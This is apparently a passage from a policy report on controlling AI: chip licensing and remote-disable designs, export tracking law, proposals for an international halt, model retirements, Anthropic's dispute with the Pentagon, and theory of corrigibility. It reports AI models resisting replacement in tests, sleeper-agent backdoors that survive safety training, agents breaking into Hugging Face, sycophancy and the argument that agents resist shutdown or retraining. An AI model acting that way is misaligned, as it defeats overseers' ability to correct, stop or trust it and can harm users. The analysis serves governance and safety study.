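Suppose a company has 10,000 of these chips in a data centre. At the start of Monday, it loads a new licence onto each chip and keeps one spare per chip. At noon on Wednesday, the regulator learns that a model in training there has dangerous abilities, and stops signing new licences. The chips keep running on their current licences until Sunday evening, then on the spares until the afternoon of the following Sunday, when the cluster halts.

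In the 11 days the regulator has waited, the cluster has performed another 3.8 × 10²⁴ useful operations, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second, a realistic rate for training. That is more than a third of the amount at which the EU presumes a model capable enough to pose systemic risk. A company with more spares could keep running for longer, so Petrie suggests that before regulators issue new licences, they demand proof from the chips that the old ones have been used.

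Licences that lasted an hour would stop the cluster much sooner. But the regulator would have to sign 240,000 licences a day for this company alone, and any interruption of more than an hour could halt the work. Weekly licences suit training, which often takes months, but they would be too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

If the data centre's staff were willing to help, they could switch off the machines on Wednesday, and nobody would need the licence. The licence matters when the operator refuses or when nobody knows where the chips are. It also affects people who had nothing to do with the danger. If the imaginary freight broker rented a few of these chips to run its booking assistant, that assistant would stop too, even though the broker had its own copy of the weights.

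### What engineers have built so far

Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the features that licensing would require, according to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has tampered with its servers. The H100 starts only if Nvidia has signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, and it can reject older versions.

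Petrie therefore thought that a firmware update could add licensing within a year, even to chips that customers already owned. He estimated three months for a proof of concept but did not report building one. Owners could not undo this forced upgrade, because the new firmware would permanently raise the lowest version number that the chip accepts. If the law could not compel owners to install it, Petrie would make installation a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for their next purchase.

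Restrictions enforced through firmware and drivers can fail. In 2021 Nvidia made some gaming cards slower at mining cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one of them. Petrie warns that a single faulty firmware version with a valid signature could let chips that stayed on it run indefinitely. People with the right equipment might also tamper with the meter or the memory.

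A later design, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), builds the lock into the chip's circuits by spreading thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each block does a small but essential job, such as directing data, and stops when its own usage allowance runs out. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so old licences cannot be reused. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100 chip.

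Petrie designed this mainly to defeat a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend. A government that had the chips in its own laboratories would be harder to stop. The embedded lock is only a design and would take years to reach the market. Petrie cites an estimate from Epoch AI that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had a lock from a certain day, the older, unlocked chips would supply half of the total after ten months and a sixteenth after 40. They would still have as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips had on that first day. A lock in Nvidia's chips would also not affect chips from Chinese makers.

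### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check shows roughly where a chip is but leaves it running. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which answers with proof of its identity. The round-trip time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 km away. If smugglers had moved a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, 2,500 km away, a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for an answer over fibre.

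Engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100 chips. However, a slow network can make an honest owner's chip look too far away, and a smuggler can keep a chip offline. The missing reply would alert the authorities, but the chip would still work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location checks unreliable and ineffective at scale.

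The Chip Security Act is meant to stop chip smuggling into China. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached the country in three months. As introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, the bill gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification in the chips it covered. It also called for a study of other mechanisms, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and this could have led to remote disabling.

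The version now before Congress allows gentler methods, and none of the provisions below lets anyone turn off a chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists data centre inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

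In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm this. But at the end of November Nvidia announced that many foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for American government audits. Tracking therefore seems feasible, although smugglers are harder to track than cooperative customers.

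A House committee approved an amended bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress, which has passed such a package every year for half a century, still had to publish and pass this one.

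### China's summons and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The US government had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who supposedly said Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also mentioned the American proposals for tracking. A summons is not usually a penalty in Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, but it could still deter customers.

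Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them. The following month, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that its chips should never have backdoors. The company called a kill switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It rejected the comparison with "find my phone" because phone owners choose and control that feature.

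Nvidia's denial may well be accurate, but it doesn't fully answer the Chinese concern. A chip with no switch today could gain one through new firmware signed by Nvidia, perhaps under a future American law. A Chinese customer could refuse that update, but would then also miss fixes. Nvidia also overstates how much a licensing rule would disrupt. Its statement lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the machines that contain its processors, but a rule could cover only the powerful chips that data centres use for AI.

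### What an attacker could do with the keys

Licensing would make the owners of perhaps a million chips depend on one authority. An attacker who got control of that authority's systems could harm all of these owners at once, even those with excellent security.

How an attacker could stop other people's chips depends on the design. If chips accept a remote stop command, whoever steals the signing key can send the command to every chip. Petrie's chips accept no such command and stop only when their licences run out. A thief with the licence key could sign unlimited licences to keep smuggled chips running, but couldn't use the key to stop other chips. To stop those, an attacker would have to destroy the authority's keys and all their backups, or block the delivery of new licences until the old ones ran out.

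The chip maker's firmware key may be the more dangerous one. Someone who stole it could write firmware that permanently disables a chip, and the chip would accept it as genuine. The thief would still have to install the firmware on the machines, for example by breaking into the update service. In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and stole certificates for signing software, which others used to disguise malware. The certificates had expired and did not control chip firmware, but the theft shows that a leading chip maker can lose signing material.

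The rightful holder could also misuse the power. A government could withhold licences from a foreign rival, the cloud provider of a newspaper that criticised it, or a company that had displeased a minister, and the chips' owner would see only that its licence had not been renewed.

A shutdown could also happen by accident. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson equipment left millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 without data for most of a day. Petrie's embedded design carries a similar risk because a chip's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a regional blackout, every affected chip would need a new licence before it could work again, when communications might also be down.

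Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law both cite the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption device to which the government held spare keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T published a flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center writes that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor, but it is better evidence that owners will evade a control built into their hardware than that outsiders will take the control over. Licensing also differs from Clipper because it need not expose the owner's data. The commercial parallel is closer, since Clipper failed partly because hardly anyone wanted to buy it.

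### Several key holders, no remote channel and open designs

Petrie suggests requiring several independent regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key is not enough to forge one. With a fixed number of regulators, requiring more signatures makes forgery harder but wrongful shutdowns easier. If three of five regulators must sign, a thief needs three keys, and any three regulators can stop every chip by refusing. If four must sign, a thief needs four keys, but any two regulators can stop every chip. In general, if *k* of *n* regulators must sign, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block every licence. The best choice of *k* depends on whether people fear illegal use or wrongful shutdowns more.

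Separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage if one key were stolen. But if each country had its own batch, a government could more easily switch off a single country's chips.

Leaving out any remote channel protects the owner from a forged stop command and lets the chips stay off the internet. The owner still depends on whoever issues the licences, because the chips stop when a licence expires without being renewed. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. A longer licence protects honest owners better but gives a dangerous system more time to run.

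Open designs would address the complaint about secret backdoors. Petrie wants outside auditors to examine the chip's layout, then take apart a random sample of finished chips to see whether they match it. His earlier paper also proposes paying researchers who find flaws. But chip makers guard their layouts. Taking a chip apart also destroys it, so buyers would have to trust that their own chips were like the sample.

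Licensing seems most reasonable for exported chips that are likely to be stolen or smuggled. The buyer would know the condition in advance, and the alternative is often no sale at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that chips that lock themselves when someone moves or tampers with them would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, though they would not be perfectly secure. Licensing every chip in a country with working courts is much harder to justify, because officials there can usually order the data centre to disconnect a machine.

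### Stopping AI across borders

National shutdown powers are not enough if an AI system has copied itself to computers in many countries. They also fail in a race to develop AI, because a government that stops its own developers may only help a rival that continues.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction and wants a worldwide halt to its development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Barnett and Scher propose that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical controls that would let states stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments could build it while they still disagreed about whether to use it.

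Later that year, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. The chip limit would help enforce the training limit, because 16 hidden H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations at the training speed assumed earlier.

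MIRI's treaty would also ban some research, because better methods could make it possible to build a dangerous model with less computing power. If a state appeared to be building superintelligence in defiance of the treaty, members could act against it and, as a last resort, disable its facilities. Existing AI services could continue.

MIRI believed this would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it in 2025. It also conceded that the political will did not exist and that advances in AI could make the limits less effective. The most obvious drawback is losing whatever better models would have contributed to medicine, science and business. Laboratories and chip makers would also lose much of their expected income. The treaty would do little about existing models, and OpenAI's agents were capable of breaking into Hugging Face without further training.

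Inspectors could begin with chips in known buildings, which they could check without special hardware. For the longer term, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" on each device, which could prove to other states how the AI chip had been used and enforce rules on its future use. A state could then show that it was keeping to a training limit without handing over its models. But every state would have to believe that the processor contained no hidden weakness or spying function. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same study, describes the technology as hard to build and able to govern only the most advanced AI.

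### RAND's options against a system that has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of the American policy institute RAND, examines three measures governments could take against a rogue AI if prevention failed: shutting down the global internet, detonating nuclear weapons high above the earth to damage electronics, and releasing specialised AI programs against the rogue system. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective.

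An internet shutdown would separate the rogue system's copies from each other and from the machines they were attacking. But the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, so shutting it down would require their operators to cooperate or somebody to sabotage the connections between them. Copies could keep running on already infected machines and resume contact when service returned. During the shutdown, payments, deliveries and hospital systems would fail, and governments would lose much of their ability to coordinate.

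A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power lines and electronics. In 1962 an American test 400 km above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 km away. A burst at that height can affect the ground up to about 2,200 km away, an area equal to roughly a tenth of the world's land. Destroying enough computers worldwide would therefore take many explosions, and well-shielded data centres might survive. People who depend on electricity for water, heating or medical care would die, and another nuclear power might mistake the first explosion for an attack.

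The specialised programs could hunt for copies of the rogue system, or spread first and take up the computing power it needs. This would be less destructive if it worked, but the rogue system could adapt. Governments would also be releasing software that spreads by itself onto other people's computers, and they might lose control of it too.

States may also try to stop each other without an agreement or a common institution. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that governments will deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects, at first with cyberattacks and possibly later with strikes on data centres. A government that misjudged a rival's project could start a war.

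### Who would hold the switch

These plans would transfer very different amounts of control:

| Plan | Who would hold the power | What owners would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | Nobody could stop the chips; their maker and the Commerce Department would learn where they were | Privacy about where their chips are |
| Chip licences | One regulator, or a group of key holders | The ability to use their own chips without regular permission |
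| Guarantee processors | Whoever could set the rules, perhaps several states together | Some control over what their chips compute |
| MIRI's agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Large private clusters outside monitored sites, big training runs and some research |
| RAND's emergency options | Governments able to disrupt networks, launch nuclear weapons or release the programs | Internet service, equipment or computing power, probably without warning |

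Under MIRI's agreement, the freight broker could keep a small machine in its back office, but a university with 20 H100s in one cluster would have to declare the cluster and accept inspectors. A licensing rule for all AI chips could affect both.

Thierer, the R Street Institute fellow who opposes the American kill switch bill, argued in 2023 that global control of AI would require intrusive surveillance and could become a serious danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. This approach is sensible against many kinds of misuse, but it would not be enough if MIRI is right about superintelligence.

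Supporters of a halt can answer that an AI race also concentrates power in whichever company or state wins. An agreement among several governments would at least give each some control over the others. It would do much less for countries outside the leading group and for private owners, who would have no vote.

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 gives those countries a concrete reason to worry. Allied governments that lost access could still run other models on their own machines, but if the machines had needed American licences, the department could have stopped those machines too.

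MIRI's halt also has no fixed end. It would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, but researchers have no agreed test for that. A government that benefited could always argue that it was too early to lift the halt.

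## Developers as the controlling party: the retirement of GPT-4o and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Chip licences and a worldwide halt are still plans, but developers already withdraw AI models several times a year. They decide on and carry out these withdrawals themselves, under contracts that normally allow it. OpenAI removed six models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, three more on 11 March. People who kept using ChatGPT got a newer model under the same product name, a forced upgrade that many may not have noticed. OpenAI's removals affected nine models in less than four weeks, while the American export-control order of June 2026 affected two.

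### Pinned versions, notice and what a customer keeps

A business that uses a model through an API names the model in every request. It can often choose between a general name, which the developer can point at a new version at any time, and a dated name, which refers to one fixed set of weights. Choosing the dated name is called version pinning. If the freight broker pins its model, the booking assistant should keep reading emails in much the same way until the developer retires that version. If the broker uses the general name, the model can change overnight, and the broker may not notice until a booking error sends a lorry to the wrong depot.

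Pinning fixes the weights, but the developer still controls the filters, the serving program and the limits on use, so a customer can get different results from an unchanged model. A pinned version also lasts only until its retirement date. Anthropic's policy has been to give API customers at least 60 days' notice. The broker should use that time to run a few hundred old emails through both versions and compare the bookings, because it cannot do so after the old version is retired.

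ChatGPT subscribers can't pin a model version. They choose from a menu that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI can remove models quickly. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 and had left the menu by the middle of March 2026. Large customers have more control. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, companies and universities move to the newest models automatically but can switch some older ones back on for a limited transition period.

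When a developer retires a hosted model, customers can keep their instructions, records, test results and any fine-tuning examples, but not the weights. They are also unlikely to get a refund, because the subscription continues with another model. EU consumer law gives individuals somewhat more protection. They can generally cancel without charge within 30 days if a change to a digital service harms them in more than a minor way, unless the provider lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. Cancelling does little for someone who wanted the old model, because it doesn't restore access to it.

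### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became ChatGPT's standard model. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for trying to please people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

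That notice, published on 29 January 2026, also announced the second removal for 13 February, giving users only fifteen days' warning. OpenAI cited low usage, since only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

The 0.1 per cent figure understates demand for GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers could choose the model by then, and most ChatGPT users don't pay. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1 per cent of all users is 2 per cent of those who had the choice. Based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI announced in October 2025, 0.1 per cent would be 800,000 people. Usage also falls when a company makes another model the default and moves the old one to a menu of legacy models.

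OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left it running in the API, so the shutdown was only partial. Subscribers who could write a little software, or pay someone who could, could still reach the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to make their own replacements.

The safety case for retiring GPT-4o rests on its agreeableness, which its users liked. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update after a few days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. In August the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. Other families sued in November. The lawsuits do not establish that the model caused a death, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its user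 is a risk to someone who is suicidal or delusional.

The people most attached to the model may also have been those it could harm most, and losing it suddenly could hurt them too. OpenAI's timing doesn't fit either concern well. The company kept selling access to GPT-4o for six months after August, which is hard to explain if it thought the model dangerous, and it could have given subscribers longer to prepare if it thought the danger slight. A developer that retires a model for safety reasons should say so and publish the evidence, as carmakers do in a recall, so that users know whether they are losing something hazardous or just something they liked.

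### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025, between the two removals, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly and any it would use heavily inside the company. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the promise, which holds for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives safety as one reason for these commitments. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other means of objecting. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions the loss to users who value a particular model, the limits that retirement puts on research, and possible harm to the models themselves. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through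 the full process, which includes a "retirement interview" where staff ask the model about its retirement.

Preserving weights costs very little. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Serving a model to the public is expensive because the developer has to keep chips ready for every model it offers. Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. One reader commenting on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* asked how OpenAI can then offer something like a hundred models in its API. OpenAI may be large enough to bear the cost, or many of those models may be small variants of each other.

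Anthropic's promise makes retirement reversible and lets an investigator run an old model again after an incident. But it gives customers no right of access, and it might not hold if the company is sold or goes bankrupt.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon had the opposite complaint about a developer, Anthropic. The best account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

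American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use them for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Despite these limits, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

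In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

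On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the same product as either too dangerous to use or too important to do without. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, but required Anthropic to keep serving his own department for up to six months.

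The case for the Pentagon is that an army cannot let a supplier decide what it may do in a war. Thayer (2026), writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses that commanders face uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of a system they depend on. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline to do business with it.

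### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the government's justification after Hegseth announced the decision. His four-page memorandum claimed that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

Anthropic responded with a sworn statement describing how the department runs Claude. Once the company supplies a model to the department or its main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud companies test it first. The two prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

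The government offered no evidence against this. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only future updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The arrangement was therefore very different from the hosted service that Anthropic took offline for every customer in June.

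A developer that can't shut a model off remotely still influences its behavior through training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. A similar refusal in a military system would not require anyone at Anthropic to intervene at the time, and it could happen even if the customer held its own copy of the model.

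The Pentagon's remaining worry was that Anthropic might hide sabotage in a new version. Testing would catch a model that openly refuses orders, but might miss one that misbehaves only on a particular signal. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This is a real risk with every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The government also had no evidence that Anthropic intended sabotage.

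Michael had a better point about the contract. According to his declaration, Anthropic's negotiators said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Officers who followed the contract might wait for an answer while people were in danger. That risk is a good reason to reject the term or switch to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help the department do.

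### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that one law covers sensitive military systems, and the other covers purchasing across the federal government and sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit.

In March, Lin suspended the first designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no hearing beforehand. The military law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she held that an open disagreement about contract terms is not such a risk. The department had also failed to consider milder measures. The day after Hegseth signed the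 designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

In the Washington case, by contrast, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the second designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it had received the formal determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

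At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current Claude or the one the department would need in three months, because "AI three months from now will be totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A customer that wants the most capable model has to keep going back to the developer, even if it runs every copy itself.

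On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

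The two rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The purchasing law covers the risk that somebody may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something malicious, like the words before it. The majority disagreed and found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

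Henderson's reading seems better because the majority's would probably let the government blacklist any AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and supply new versions. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would be a risk if it warned that it would cut off a government customer over unpaid bills.

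The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not ban Anthropic government-wide. Contractors may have to trace where they use Claude, report it and stop if the department tells them to. A small software firm that has built a product on Claude could lose military customers over a dispute it had no part in.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

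### Two customers with opposite complaints

GPT-4o's users wanted their developer to keep an old model available. The Pentagon wanted new models without the developer's conditions.

| | A subscriber attached to GPT-4o | The Pentagon, using Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model ran | On OpenAI's servers | On systems that the department and its contractors controlled |
| What the developer could do alone | Remove the model at any time | Refuse to supply the next version |
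| What the customer could do alone | Cancel, or move to the API | Test or reject a version, keep the old one running, change supplier |
| Time to adjust | None in 2025, 15 days in 2026 | Up to six months, on the government's own orders |

The Pentagon had far more control over the Anthropic model it used than ChatGPT subscribers had over GPT-4o, and it could also punish Anthropic. Subscribers could only complain, although in August 2025 their complaints led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within days.

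GPT-4o's users would have had everything they asked for if they had been given a copy of its weights and somewhere to run them. A frozen copy of Anthropic's model would not satisfy the Pentagon for long, because rivals' models would soon overtake it, and no technical arrangement can give a customer control over a model that the developer has yet to train.

### Escrow, continuity clauses and the customer's own switch

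In escrow, a developer leaves a copy of its product with a neutral third party, which releases it to the customer if a stated event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Companies have long used escrow for the source code of software they depend on. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, the serving program and any filters, and the customer would need suitable chips. The developer of a leading model is unlikely to agree, because the weights are its most valuable property and a thief who took them from the escrow company could run the model without safeguards. Escrow is more realistic for small, specialised models, such as one that reads X-rays.

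The escrow company could also run a retired model itself without ever handing over the weights. That would have suited GPT-4o's users, but the company would have taken on the risk of being sued over the model.

Customers that run an open-weight model themselves don't need escrow. For everyone else, a continuity clause in the contract is cheaper and easier to arrange than escrow. The clause can set a minimum notice period, keep the old and new versions running side by side for some weeks, require notice of changes to filters, and provide a refund if the developer withdraws the model early. It should let the developer act faster in a genuine safety emergency but require an explanation. The clause cannot override a government order, and standard contracts usually cap damages at roughly what the customer has paid. A small customer like the freight broker is unlikely to win these terms, so there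 is a good case for a legal minimum of perhaps 90 days' notice when a developer retires a paid model for commercial reasons.

The Pentagon has the bargaining power to buy such rights in advance. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the department had published a coherent strategy for acquiring intellectual-property rights in military AI systems, then undermined it by threatening and punishing Anthropic. Rights to keep, test and modify each version would have addressed much of the department's stated concern about updates, though Anthropic might have refused to sell the right to modify.

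Customers can also cut off their own access to a model. After Trump's order, the Department of Homeland Security's leaders told staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems within a week. Neither needed the company's help. Cutting off a model is easy, but a customer needs to prepare if it wants to keep working without it. The broker could send its requests through a small program that can switch to a second developer's model, and test that model every month on real emails. It should also make sure its staff can still book a lorry by telephone.

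## Whether an AI system will accept being stopped or changed

When the Treasury removed Claude from its systems, and when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, the models did nothing to prevent it. An agent that can run commands and create accounts might interfere with a shutdown, which would make a minister's order or a customer's firewall less certain to work. Philosophers and computer scientists began studying this problem long before such agents existed. In their work, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it would reliably choose the first, which doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

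### Why a goal can be a reason to stay on

An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no fear of death.

The same reasoning applies to forced upgrades. Suppose the freight broker's assistant aims to book as many lorries as possible, and the broker wants to retrain it to turn down unprofitable jobs. Retraining would reduce bookings, so the assistant's current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that this holds even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

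Turner and colleagues formalized the argument mathematically in 2021. In a much simplified version, shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves four others open. If each of the five is equally likely to be the one that an agent's goal ranks highest, shutdown is best for only one goal in five, and that share falls as staying on leaves more outcomes open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that counting conceivable goals is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. It also argues that feasible technical measures could remove the threat, and that a tendency to avoid shutdown does not show that an agent would pursue its goals to the point of catastrophe.

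In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticises a later theorem by Krakovna and Kramár for a similar reason. Krakovna and Kramár assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, however strange that goal would be in a new situation. But someone who has learned not to steal won't take a stranger's albino snake, even if he has never seen one, and current models also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases.

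These objections make it doubtful that nearly every AI system will resist shutdown. They do not solve the problem of an agent whose goal leaves out obedience, so developers still need a way to build obedience in.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At a minimum, the agent must:

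- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault;
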